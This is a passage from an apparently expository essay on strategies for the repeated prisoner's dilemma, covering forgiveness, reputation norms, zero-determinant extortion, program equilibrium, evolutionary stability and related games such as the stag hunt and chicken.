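The method works only if opponents behave consistently enough for a departure to stand out. Au and Nau say that most programs in the competition did, and they attribute much of their own success to this. This is some evidence for the third rule, since a player's accidents are easier to recognise when its behaviour follows a clear pattern. But the competition included only slips, so it did not test how well DBS handles misperceptions.

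An opponent can also exploit the benefit of the doubt. Au and Nau describe a "hypocrite" that usually plays tit for tat but occasionally attacks without provocation. If its attacks are rare enough, DBS can't distinguish them from accidents. Messages would not fully solve the problem, since a hypocrite can apologise too. Au and Nau believe that no protocol is guaranteed to reveal which moves were accidents unless the players trust each other completely. A contrite player's apology is harder to fake, because the player gives up points by cooperating while it is punished.

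### When others are watching

In a community, onlookers also judge how people treat each other, and they may help or refuse to help someone they have never dealt with because of that person's reputation. Researchers call this indirect reciprocity. If onlookers treated every refusal to help as an attack, anyone who punished an attacker by refusing to help would get a bad reputation.

Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa identified eight social norms, now known as the "leading eight", that avoid this problem. All eight classify each person as good or bad. Someone who helps a good person is judged good, and someone who refuses to is judged bad. A good person who refuses to help a bad one is still judged good, because the refusal counts as justified punishment. The norms differ only in how they judge a good person who helps a bad one, and how they judge bad people's treatment of each other. One of the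 eight applies the rules of contrite tit for tat to everyone's dealings with everyone else.

When all information is public, populations that follow the leading eight norms cooperate fully and resist invasion by other strategies, according to earlier results summarised in *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic rules* (Murase and Hilbe, 2023). Public information means that everybody agrees about everybody's reputation, even if the shared verdict is sometimes wrong.

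*Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) dropped this assumption. In its model, each observer keeps a private record, misses some events and misreads others. Most of the leading eight were no longer stable. Even when one of them evolved, cooperation could fall considerably if errors were common.

The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Quantitative social norms favor the evolution of cooperation* attributes the breakdown to disagreements that multiply. Suppose Bob helps someone, but Charlie mistakenly sees him refuse. Charlie now thinks Bob is bad, while Alice still thinks Bob is good. When Charlie refuses to help Bob, he believes he is punishing a wrongdoer, but Alice sees him turn away a good person and decides that Charlie is bad. If she then refuses to help Charlie, anyone who still thinks well of him will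 think less of her. A misperception sets off a feud between two contrite players in the same way, but here each new act can divide more people.

Observers could settle some of these disagreements by telling each other what they saw. According to a news report, *Scientists develop new and more realistic model of human interaction* (2018), Hilbe's team had early numerical evidence that communication reduces errors and increases cooperation. Generosity seems to help less here than it does between two players. When researchers added it to the leading eight strategies, private errors still prevented lasting cooperation.

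As another remedy, *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023) proposes replacing the labels "good" and "bad" with a score. Observers raise or lower a person's score after each act they see and cooperate with anyone whose score is high enough. If a score of 3 or higher counts as good, someone with a score of 5 who loses a point through a misreading is still good, and later observations can restore the point. Four of the eight norms proved robust to private and unreliable information when observers kept scores. Like DBS, the method changes a verdict only after repeated evidence, so someone with a high score can presumably get away with an occasional attack.

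## Does being predictable invite exploitation?

A player that judges every attack correctly may still fail to deter the next one if its opponent cannot work out how it will respond. Axelrod counted clarity among the four properties that made strategies successful, because an opponent can recognise a clear pattern and adapt to it. However, the opponent may adapt by exploiting the pattern.

### The case for clarity

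If your opponent tosses a coin to choose each move, nothing you do affects its moves, so you average 3 points by always defecting and 1.5 by always cooperating. You have the same reason to defect against a strategy that only looks random. According to Axelrod, some tournament entries failed because they combined chance with so much complexity that other programs could not tell them from a random player, and so had no incentive to cooperate.

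Tit for tat is much easier to recognise. Within a few rounds, an opponent can see that tit for tat copies its previous move. If δ is at least 2/3, the opponent's best reply is to cooperate. In Axelrod's first tournament, tit for tat's score against Downing depended on Downing detecting this kind of pattern.

Clarity helps only if the best reply to your rule is also good for you. An opponent who knows that you play tit for two tats will attack in every other round of a long match, averaging 4 points a round and leaving you 1.5. So it makes sense to judge a rule by what you would score if you published it and your opponent chose the reply that scored highest for them. Tit for tat scores 3 by this test, and some strategies score more.

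### A rule that profits from being known

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, described a class of memory-one strategies that they called zero-determinant. A player who uses one can force a linear relation between the two players' average scores, whatever the other player does.

Their main example is an extortionate strategy. It cooperates with probability 11/13 after CC, 1/2 after CD and 7/26 after DC, and it never cooperates after DD. If s_X is the extortioner's average score in a long match and s_Y is the opponent's, the strategy enforces

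s_X − 1 = 3(s_Y − 1).

If both players always defect, each earns 1 point a round. The extortioner's surplus above 1 point a round is always three times the opponent's.

The original proof uses a determinant that equals zero, hence the name. *Partners or rivals?* (Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund, 2015) gives a simpler argument without determinants. Over a long match, the extortioner's rate of cooperation is the same whether you start counting in round 1 or round 2. The changes in its probability of cooperating from one round to the next must therefore average zero. After CC, for example, that probability goes from 1, since it has just cooperated, to 11/13, a change of −2/13, or −4/26.

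| Outcome (extortioner's move first) | Change in the extortioner's cooperation | Extortioner's surplus | Opponent's surplus | Extortioner's surplus minus three times the opponent's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | −4/26 | 2 | 2 | −4 |
| CD | −13/26 | −1 | 4 | −13 |
| DC | +7/26 | 4 | −1 | +7 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each number in the last column is 26 times the change in cooperation. These changes average out to zero over a long match, so the last column does too, which gives the relation above. The opponent can influence how often each outcome occurs, but it cannot change that average.

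If the opponent always cooperates, only CC and DC occur. The balance requires seven rounds of CC for every four of DC, so the opponent averages 7/11 × 3 = 1.91 points and the extortioner averages 7/11 × 3 + 4/11 × 5 = 3.73. Here is how some other opponents do:

| Opponent | Opponent's average | Extortioner's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1.91 | 3.73 |
| Coin toss | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| Tit for tat | 1 | 1 |
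| Always defect | 1 | 1 |
| The same extortionate strategy | 1 | 1 |

In a long match, tit for tat averages the same score as its opponent, and under the relation, the two averages can be equal only at 1 point each.

An opponent gets its highest possible score by cooperating every time, but this benefits the extortioner even more. Press and Dyson simulated an extortioner that demanded five times the opponent's surplus. The opponents began by always defecting, then changed their strategy in small steps that raised their own score. Every opponent ended up cooperating fully and scored 1.59 points, while the extortioner scored 3.94.

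A longer memory would not have helped. Press and Dyson proved that, against a memory-one player, some memory-one strategy can achieve anything that a player with a longer memory can. Extortion is limited because the opponent needs a reason to cooperate. As the extortioner demands a larger multiple, its best possible score approaches 4.33, but the opponent's approaches 1, which it could get by defecting. At a multiple of one, the same formula can produce tit for tat.

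Other zero-determinant strategies fix the opponent's score, though no player can fix its own score this way. A player who cooperates with probabilities 3/4, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 after CC, CD, DC and DD holds any opponent to an average of exactly 2 points. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund had already found strategies of this type in 1997.

Hilbe and colleagues extended the theory to matches that may end after any round. With the payoffs used here, their conditions imply that a player can enforce a threefold surplus only if δ is at least 9/13, or about 0.69. Dimou and McAvoy (2025), in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, say the theory is still incomplete for such games and for strategies with long memories.

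According to Hilbe and colleagues, economists were less impressed by extortion because the folk theorem already allowed very unequal bargains. In the example of Ann and Bob, the threat of endless defection kept Ann to a bargain that gave her 1.5 points a round and Bob 4. But that threat works only if Ann wants to maximise her payoff, whereas a zero-determinant strategy enforces its relation between the scores whatever the opponent wants.

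### Refusing to be extorted

Press and Dyson say that the outcome depends on whether the opponent thinks the extortioner might change strategy. If so, the game becomes an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. The opponent may refuse to cooperate, which lowers both players' payoffs, in the hope of a better offer. Refusing is pointless if the extortioner's strategy is fixed.

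The opponent could also make a counteroffer with a strategy of the same type. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied generous zero-determinant strategies, which do far better than extortionate ones in evolving populations. Generous strategies take mutual cooperation (R = 3) as the baseline instead of mutual defection. One example cooperates with probability 1 after CC, 1/4 after CD, 11/12 after DC and 1/3 after DD. If s_G is the generous player's average and s_O is the opponent's, it enforces

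3 − s_G = 3(3 − s_O).

If the scores fall below 3, the generous player falls short by three times as much as the opponent. A constant defector averages 2.23 points, while the generous player averages only 0.69. But the defector would have earned 3 by cooperating, so it has reason to stop defecting.

When this player meets the extortioner from the first example, both relations hold, so the generous player must score 1.5 and the extortioner 2.5. Either player could score higher by switching to always cooperating while the other kept its strategy. The generous player would then get 1.91, or the extortioner would get 3.

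The mathematician Ethan Akin discusses this standoff in a letter to Inference (2021). He thinks the generous player has the more credible threat, because it can keep both scores below 3 by holding out, and both would get 3 if the extortioner gave in. He says that Press favours the extortioner and calls the question a matter of opinion. The payoffs alone don't determine who will give in, since each player would rather the other did. The result depends on who can convincingly refuse to change. Akin compares a match between two extortioners to a game of chicken, in which both do terribly until one submits.

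### Partners and rivals

Some strategies, such as partner strategies, are safe to publish without being extortionate. Hilbe and colleagues define a partner as a nice strategy that keeps its opponent's average payoff below R whenever its own falls below R, so an opponent never gains by exploiting it.

This protects a partner from an opponent that tries to maximize its own score, but not from one that is willing to accept a lower score to outscore the partner, as the constant defector did in the last example. A rival strategy can't be outscored, because it never earns less than its opponent.

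Akin found a simple test for partners in long matches. Write p_CD for the probability that a player cooperates after CD, and so on. A nice memory-one strategy is a partner exactly when

(T − R) × p_DD < (R − P) × (1 − p_CD) and

(T − R) × p_DC < (R − S) × (1 − p_CD).

With the payoffs used here, these become p_DD < 1 − p_CD and 2p_DC < 3(1 − p_CD).

Hilbe and colleagues show why two inequalities are enough. The first ensures that a constant defector averages less than 3. The second does the same for an opponent that attacks after every round of mutual cooperation and otherwise cooperates. If neither of these opponents can average 3, any other opponent can do so only by letting the partner average 3 as well.

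In a long match, a memory-one strategy is a rival if it never cooperates after DD and p_CD + p_DC is at most 1. (In shorter matches it must also never be the first to cooperate, because it might not recover the points it lost.)

| Strategy | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Partner? | Rival? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Generous tit for tat (one quarter) | 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 | Yes | No |
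| Generous tit for tat (one half) | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | No | No |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | No | No |
| Extortionate example | 11/13 | 1/2 | 7/26 | 0 | No | Yes |
| Generous zero-determinant example | 1 | 1/4 | 11/12 | 1/3 | Yes | No |

Generous tit for tat is a partner if it forgives less than a third of defections, the limit from Molander's formula. It is never a rival, because a constant defector always outscores it.

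Tit for tat is both a partner and a rival only if nobody makes mistakes, because even rare mistakes lead two tit-for-tat players to retaliate against each other repeatedly. Forgiving some defections would restore their cooperation but let a constant defector outscore them.

### Friendly rivals

Murase and Baek use the term "friendly rival" for a strategy that is both a partner and a rival even when players sometimes make mistakes. Such a strategy needs a memory of at least two rounds. Yi, Baek and Choi described one such strategy, TFT-ATFT, in 2017. It normally plays tit for tat, but after defecting by mistake it switches to "anti-tit-for-tat" and does the opposite of the other player's last move until cooperation returns.

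With a memory of three rounds, players can recover faster. Murase and Baek used a supercomputer to search all the memory-three strategies that never randomise and found about 7 trillion friendly rivals, or roughly one in 2.6 million. They singled out one that they could describe in five rules, whose initials spell its name, CAPRI:

1. *Cooperate* if both players have cooperated in all three remembered rounds.
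2. *Accept* punishment if you broke mutual cooperation by mistake. Keep cooperating while the other player retaliates.
3. *Punish* the other player with a single defection if it broke mutual cooperation, and then cooperate again.
4. *Recover* cooperation if either player cooperates during mutual defection.
5. *In* all other cases, defect.

The next table shows what happens when the second player slips in round 2.

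| Round | Two TFT-ATFT players | Points | Two CAPRI players | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, C | 3, 3 | C, C | 3, 3 |
| 2 | C, D (slip) | 0, 5 | C, D (slip) | 0, 5 |
| 3 | D, D | 1, 1 | D, C | 5, 0 |
| 4 | D, C | 5, 0 | C, C | 3, 3 |
| 5 | C, C | 3, 3 | C, C | 3, 3 |

The CAPRI players make the same moves as two contrite tit-for-tat players would. They don't need a separate record of each other's standing, because the last three rounds show who defected first and whether that player has been punished.

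These rules need at least three rounds of memory. Suppose Bob attacks, accepts his punishment and then attacks again just as Alice returns to cooperation. Over those three rounds he earns 10 points and she earns 5. If Alice remembers only two rounds, she may have to cooperate, because the rules that repair an honest mistake also require cooperation here, and Bob can repeat the sequence. With three rounds of memory, she can recognise the pattern and defect under the fifth rule.

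Murase and Baek argue that a friendly rival can safely announce its strategy, because no opponent can use the information to get ahead in the long run. Announcing it may even help, since an opponent can do no better than to adopt the same strategy. A player can use CAPRI without knowing the exact payoffs, which are needed to calculate a zero-determinant strategy.

These guarantees cover only very long matches between two players in which the only errors are rare slips, where a player makes a move it didn't intend. If one of two CAPRI players instead misperceives a single move, they go through three rounds of one-sided attacks and then both defect until another error breaks the pattern.

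CAPRI is also unforgiving towards well-meaning players who follow a different rule. Like contrite tit for tat, it can restore cooperation with tit for tat after its own mistaken defection, but not after tit for tat's. When tit for tat retaliates against CAPRI's punishment, CAPRI treats this as a new attack, and both end up defecting. Being a friendly rival prevents CAPRI from being outscored, but it does not ensure a good score against opponents whose rules fail to restore cooperation with it.

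### How people respond to extortion

In 2014, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski had people play against extortionate and generous programs. They report that the extortionate programs outscored their human opponents in every game, but the generous programs earned more on average. Full cooperation was the best reply to every program, yet people cooperated more over time only with the generous ones. If they had simply adjusted their play to earn more, they would have learned to cooperate with the extortionate programs too.

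The finding in that study's title, *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, did not hold in a later experiment. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, the extortionate program earned more than the generous one when the match was long enough and participants knew they were playing a computer. Once they had learned the game, people cooperated about as often with either program. More than half of the extortionate players finished with an average above the payoff for mutual cooperation. A 2015 preprint with nearly the same title, *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma*, reports that most people gradually gave in.

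The difference fits Press and Dyson's account. People have reason to refuse an unfair share if refusing might change the other player's behaviour, and they may not expect it to change a computer's. A long match also gives them time to learn that resistance doesn't work. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* reports that extortion is harder to discourage when players receive a bonus for being more competitive.

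An extortioner may therefore do better if people know it is a machine that will not change its strategy. A player can persuade an extortioner to stop only if the extortioner is willing to change.

### Programs that read each other's code

In a repeated game, players usually have to infer each other's rules from their moves. Computer programs could instead read each other's code. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, explain how this can make cooperation possible even in a single round, when neither player can retaliate later. Alice and Bob each submit a program that can read the other program's code before choosing a move.

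The simplest solution is a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Moshe Tennenholtz analysed it in 2004, and others had described it before him. If Alice and Bob both submit this program, each earns 3. If Bob changes his program in any way, Alice's program defects, and he can earn at most 1. So neither can gain by changing programs.

This works only if the programs match exactly. Two programs written for the same purpose would defect against each other if one contained an extra line of code. A program could instead run the other program to predict its move, but if both do this, each waits for the other and neither ever finishes.

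Oesterheld proposed a way around the problem in 2019. His program, εGroundedFairBot, cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, say 1%. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would play against it and copies that move. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but each has a 1% chance of ending the chain by cooperating. The chain lasts 100 steps on average. Every earlier program in the chain then copies the cooperation of the one it simulated, so both original programs cooperate.

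A program that always defects earns 5 points against εGroundedFairBot 1% of the time and 1 point otherwise, for an average of 1.04. Defecting only some of the time also lowers a program's score below 3. εGroundedFairBot works much like tit for tat, except that it copies what its opponent would do instead of what the opponent did in the previous round. It also doesn't require the opponent to have the same code. Other researchers have designed programs that cooperate only if they can prove that the other program will cooperate too.

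*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023) points out that full transparency is rare in practice and allows many equilibria, some of them worse for the players than those of the original game. The paper proposes showing each program only a number that measures how different the two programs are.

In its example, which sets T at 4 instead of 5, each owner chooses a threshold, and their program cooperates if this number is no higher than that threshold. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1. If both thresholds are 1, both programs always cooperate and earn 3. If Bob lowers his to 0.9, his program defects 20% of the time, but he also opens a gap that makes Alice's program defect 10% of the time, and his average falls to 2.9.

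### The bully who wants to be understood

Being readable does not always lead to fair results. *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2001) studies programs that negotiate only through their moves. A "best response" program chooses its moves as if they had no effect on its opponent's behaviour. A strategy called Bully exploits this by repeating whichever move gives it the highest score once the opponent has adapted.

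In Chicken, the strategy Bully, which always attacks, can exploit an opponent that learns. Suppose both players earn 3 if they both hold back and 1 if they both attack. If only one attacks, the attacker earns 3.5 and the other earns 1.5. An opponent that works out Bully's strategy will hold back, because 1.5 is better than 1, and Bully then earns 3.5 every round. Bully does badly only if the opponent fails to understand it or is another Bully, since both players then keep attacking, so the victim would be better off if it seemed unable to learn.

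The Bully strategy gains nothing in the prisoner's dilemma, because the best reply to constant defection is to defect. To exploit an adaptive opponent in that game, a player has to reward some cooperation, as Press and Dyson's extortion strategy does.

A player can also use commitment to secure a fair result. The Godfather strategy offers a pair of moves that benefits both players, and it punishes an opponent that doesn't play its part. In the prisoner's dilemma, this strategy amounts to tit for tat.

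However, punishment can also hurt the punisher. In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019) look for the behaviour that hurts the punisher least while still hurting the other player enough to deter it. They assume that the other player will respond in its own best interest, so their method offers less protection against a bully that has committed to never adapting.

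## Does any strategy stay on top once the others adapt?

Axelrod's simulation of further tournaments included no new programs. In a real population, new strategies keep appearing, through mutation in animals or because people experiment, and a strategy that beat the earlier ones may lose to the new ones.

In 1973, the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price proposed a test of whether a strategy can withstand newcomers. Suppose nearly everyone in a large population plays A and a few players try B. A is evolutionarily stable if, for every possible B, one of these conditions holds:

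- A scores more against A than B does.
- B scores the same against A as A does, but A scores more against B than B scores against itself.

Almost all matches are against A, so scores against A usually decide the matter, and the second condition breaks ties.

Without errors, tit for tat fails the test. At δ = 0.9, tit for tat and always cooperate each earn 30 points per match, whether they play each other or themselves, so neither condition holds. *Observations on Cooperation* (2020) notes that repeated games rarely have evolutionarily stable strategies. A weaker standard, neutral stability, requires only that no rare newcomer does better than A. Tit for tat meets this standard when δ is high, but so do infinitely many other strategies.

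### How success spreads

In the standard model of a very large population, the replicator equation, a strategy's share x changes at the rate

dx/dt = x(f − φ),

where f is the strategy's average score and φ is the average across the population. Strategies that score above average spread, and the rest shrink. If half the players use tit for tat and half always defect, they average 19.5 and 12 points at δ = 0.9. If players then leave offspring, or attract imitators, in proportion to their scores, tit for tat's share rises from 50% to 62% in one generation.

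Luck also matters in smaller populations. Stewart and Plotkin's simulations repeatedly pick two players at random and give the first a chance to copy the second. The chance is one half if their scores are equal and higher if the second player scored more. A newcomer that scores the same as everyone else still has a 1/N chance of eventually taking over a population of N players. Selection favours a newcomer if its chance of taking over is above 1/N.

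### Two newcomers can unseat tit for tat

Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum argued in 1987 that no pure strategy, meaning one that never randomises, is evolutionarily stable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma when future rounds matter enough. When two kinds of newcomer are present together, one of them can do better than the established strategy, rather than only tie with it.

Suppose a few players using tit for two tats and a few using suspicious tit for tat join a population that plays tit for tat. Suspicious tit for tat defects in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. The table shows the expected payoff to the player on the left in each match at δ = 0.9.

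| | Against tit for tat | Against tit for two tats | Against suspicious tit for tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 30 | 30 | 23.7 |
| Tit for two tats | 30 | 30 | 27 |
| Suspicious tit for tat | 26.3 | 32 | 10 |

When a suspicious player defects in the first round, tit for tat retaliates, which starts a cycle of retaliation. Tit for two tats ignores that first defection, and both players cooperate from round 2. It therefore gains on tit for tat as long as some suspicious players are around. Suspicious players do badly at first, so new ones have to keep appearing. But once tit for two tats makes up more than about 26% of the population, a player who defects every other round outscores everyone else.

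The same method works against any pure strategy A. One newcomer, B, opens with the move that A never opens with. Because A doesn't randomise, its reply in round 2 is fixed. B defects from then on if it sees that reply and cooperates from then on if it sees the other one. A second newcomer plays exactly like A, except that it answers B's opening with the other reply. It never meets that opening when it plays A or itself, so it scores the same as A in those matches. Against B it scores more than A, provided the match is likely to last long enough for the gain from B's cooperation to outweigh any loss in round 2.

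### What mistakes change

The near-copy can spread because A players never use their response to B's opening against each other, so a player can change that response without lowering its score. Once players make mistakes, every sequence of moves happens sometimes, and a bad response to a rare sequence lowers a player's score.

Boyd showed in 1989 that when players sometimes make mistakes, a pure strategy can be evolutionarily stable if it is strictly the best reply to itself after every possible sequence of moves. Always defect and contrite tit for tat both meet this condition. Among contrite players, for example, an unconditional cooperator would tie with the others if no one made mistakes, but it gives up 2 points each time it fails to punish a partner's mistake.

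The protection can be weak, however. If 1% of moves are slips, the unconditional cooperator loses only about 0.2 points in a ten-round match worth almost 30. A strategy that responds wrongly to a sequence that takes two slips to produce would lose far less, and in a small population luck could easily outweigh that loss.

Changing the rules of the game can also create stability. *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (2026) studies a game in which the players start again after certain departures from an expected sequence of moves. This game has stable sequences to which a population returns after a small disturbance.

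### How peaceable populations fall

When everyone plays tit for tat and nobody errs, unconditional cooperators can multiply by chance because they behave exactly like everyone else. At δ = 0.9, a defector expects 14 points from a match with tit for tat and 50 from one with an unconditional cooperator, while those two strategies earn 30 against each other or themselves. Defectors therefore do better than both once unconditional cooperators exceed 4/9 (about 44%) of the population. In a population of 100, a single unconditional cooperator has only about a one in 45 chance of producing that many by luck, but new ones keep appearing.

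Defectors then take over, and a cluster of reciprocators can later displace them, as described earlier.

*Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2005) reported this cycle in simulated finite populations whose members could use only always defect, tit for tat and always cooperate. According to *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (Bladon, Galla and McKane, 2010), each match lasted ten rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.1. The model slightly reduced tit for tat's payoff because it had to remember its opponent's last move. Always cooperate had no such reduction, so selection favoured it over tit for tat even without luck.

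Suppose the cost is 0.8 points a match. Tit for tat then earns more than always defect only once it makes up just over 10% of a population where everyone else defects. Always defect is the only one of the three strategies where a lone player who switches is sure to do worse, and theory for infinitely large populations would predict that it wins. But in a finite population, tit for tat can pass the 10% threshold by chance. Imhof and colleagues found that the population could even spend almost all its time playing tit for tat, because although it kept leaving that strategy, the other stages of the cycle could be short by comparison.

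Errors also favor unconditional cooperators, who don't get into feuds. Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, calculated the steps of the cycle for a population of 100. One tit-for-tat player has a 1.3% chance of taking over a population of defectors, slightly above the 1% expected by chance. Unconditional cooperators can then easily displace tit for tat, and defectors displace the cooperators.

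Random events can also keep the cycle going where a model without them would predict a steady mix of strategies. Bladon and colleagues showed mathematically that chance births and deaths can set off repeated swings between cooperation and defection. These swings depend on the mutation rate and which strategies the model includes. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (2025) uses the same three-strategy model to argue that researchers should choose strategies without bias and make them computationally equivalent.

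### Indirect invasion

García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, removed the limit on the number of strategies by letting players be finite state machines of any size. A mutation can add or delete a state, or change what the machine does in a state or where it goes next, so any machine can eventually turn into any other. In the runs they show, populations of 512 or 1,024 players keep moving between cooperation and defection. These runs use δ = 0.75 and T = 4 instead of 5.

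An established strategy is usually replaced through what is called an indirect invasion. A newcomer that ties with it spreads by luck, and the newcomer's presence lets in a third strategy that could not have invaded directly. For example, unconditional cooperators replace tit for tat, and defectors then replace the cooperators.

Populations can escape from defection in the same way. Suspicious tit for tat ties with always defect, because they defect against each other in every round. Suppose it drifts up to a little over 10% of the population at δ = 0.9. A player who cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies the other's last move will outscore the defectors. It averages only 8.1 points against a defector, but 27 against a suspicious player, who starts cooperating in round 2. Extortionate strategies may also help, because they tie with defectors but reward cooperation. Hilbe, Nowak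 and Sigmund, in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012), concluded that extortion cannot be an outcome of evolution but can help cooperation get started.

García and van Veelen proved in 2016 that every equilibrium of the repeated game without errors has such a path out. To measure how often populations take these paths, they classified each population by the strategies that made up at least 90% of it. They then checked whether the newcomers that displaced an equilibrium had first tied with it. These indirect invasions accounted for more than 80% of the exits in populations above 500, and for up to 100% at 1,000.

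More intelligent strategies would not solve the problem, because the proof covers every deterministic strategy, including those that no computer could run. García and van Veelen conclude that the level of cooperation depends more on which newcomers tend to appear. However, their machines never make mistakes, and Boyd's result relies on mistakes. Some evidence suggests that occasional mistakes don't end the cycles in practice. García and van Veelen report that Kristian Lindgren found similar cycles in 1991, in simulations that included a version with mistakes and ran for up to 90,000 generations.

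### Strategies that recognise their own kind

*Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2017) tested 164 strategies in finite populations using the Moran process. In this process, one player at a time reproduces, with more successful players more likely to do so, and the offspring replaces a random member of the population. Some of the strategies had been trained for this process. The strategies that best resisted invasion had developed a "handshake", an opening pattern of moves by which they recognised copies of themselves. Strategies trained to maximise their own payoff were the best invaders but resisted invasion less well.

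A simple handshake strategy shows why this works. It defects in round 1. If the other player also defects, it cooperates until that player defects again; otherwise, it defects for the rest of the match. At δ = 0.9, two players using this strategy expect 28 points each, only 2 fewer than two tit-for-tat players. Against it, a tit-for-tat newcomer expects 9 points and a constant defector 13.6. Tit-for-tat newcomers would have to play more than 90% of their matches against each other to outscore the handshake players, compared with 5% in a population of constant defectors.

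This kind of robustness comes from attacking strangers first, so a population with it would shut out cooperative newcomers as firmly as hostile ones. The population would not be permanently safe either, because a newcomer could perform the handshake and then cooperate unconditionally. This newcomer would score as well as the established strategy and eventually let in exploiters.

### How much of the time do populations cooperate?

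If new strategies can displace any winner, a better measure of robustness is the share of time a population spends cooperating, or near a given kind of strategy. By this measure, generous strategies do well in large populations. Stewart and Plotkin (2013) called a strategy evolutionarily robust if, in a population of N players, no newcomer has more than a 1/N chance of replacing it. A newcomer that does equally well can still replace a robust strategy by chance, but selection doesn't favour any newcomer over it.

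They derived an exact condition for generous zero-determinant strategies to be robust in a population of N players when scores only slightly affect who copies whom. Such a strategy is robust if the generous player's shortfall from the mutual-cooperation payoff is larger than the opponent's, but at most (2N − 1)/(N + 1) times as large. This limit is 1.25 in a population of three and approaches 2 as the population grows. The earlier example, with a multiple of 3, is too generous to be robust.

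Stewart and Plotkin also ran simulations in which newcomers could use any memory-one strategy. All but very small populations spent over 100 times longer near robust generous strategies than they would have by chance. This was not necessarily most of their time, because these strategies are only a tiny fraction of those possible. In very small populations, extortioners and defectors did better. With only two players, for example, lowering the other's score helps a player as much as raising its own.

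The result depends on which new strategies can appear. *Direct reciprocity in structured populations* (van Veelen, García and colleagues, 2012) allowed every strategy that a finite state machine can play and found that repetition alone led to more defection than cooperation. Cooperation became common when players were also slightly more likely than chance to meet others who used the same strategy.

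Payoffs can also evolve. In *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games*, Stewart and Plotkin (2014) let mutations change the benefit and cost of cooperation. Their populations of 100 players started with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, and each extra point of cost raised the benefit by 1.25 points. At first most players cooperated, so selection favoured costlier cooperation, which had a larger net gain. But this lowered the ratio of benefit to cost, which determines how well cooperative strategies resist defectors.

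When the cost reaches 7, the benefit is 10.5. Mutual cooperation then gives each player 3.5 points instead of the original 2, but the share of defections that is safe to forgive has fallen from two thirds to one third. In the simulations, defectors eventually took over, and the average payoff often fell even though cooperation could have yielded more than before.

The collapse depended on how costs and benefits were linked. Cooperation remained stable when benefits could rise without raising costs. It became more common when costs rose faster than benefits, because selection then favoured cooperation with lower costs.

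## What changes when the game is different or the players want different things?

In the prisoner's dilemma, both players know which move is the attack, and attacking always earns more in that round. Other games can lack either feature, which changes what a player following the three rules should do.

### The stag hunt and chicken

The stag hunt and chicken are well-known games that use the same four payoffs in a different order. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can leave to chase hares. In chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each wants the other to swerve. Hunting the stag and swerving count as cooperation, and chasing hares and driving on count as defection. The table shows your own points.

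| Game | Both cooperate | You cooperate, the other defects | You defect, the other cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Stag hunt | 5 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

In the stag hunt, you lose 2 points by defecting against a cooperator, so the only reason to defect is fear that the other player will. In a single round, cooperating has the higher expected score if the other player has more than a one-third chance of cooperating. The earlier example of a first strike that ends the game was a stag hunt too, since each player preferred peace but might attack out of fear.

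When defecting against a cooperator already lowers the defector's own payoff, retaliation isn't needed as a deterrent, and it can do a lot of damage. After one accidental defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting and average 1.5 points a round instead of 5. Each loses 3.5 points a round, compared with 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma. A player can forgive any share of defections without making defection profitable. It should still stop cooperating with someone who always defects, but only to protect itself.

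Clarity is especially useful in the stag hunt because the other player will want to cooperate if you convince it that you will. A promise alone may not be convincing, though, because a player who plans to defect also earns more if the other cooperates (3 points instead of 1).

Chicken reverses the advice for a single round, because attacking earns more points on average if the chance that the other player cooperates is above one third. If the other player attacks, you earn 1 point by giving way and 0 by hitting back, so you now lose a point that round by retaliating.

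Hitting back can still be worth that loss. Suppose your opponent has attacked in every round, and you give up 1 point to hit back once and see whether the attacks stop. If they do, you get 3 points instead of 1 in each later round, a gain of 18 points at δ = 0.9. Hitting back is therefore worth trying if its chance of working is above 1/18, or about 6%. It always fails against Bully, the strategy described earlier that never stops attacking.

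Tit for tat is also a weaker deterrent in this version of chicken. A player who attacks once and accepts the punishment earns 5 points and then 1, the same total as from two rounds of cooperation. If the match ends before the punishment, the attacker earns more than by cooperating.

### When players prefer different ways to cooperate

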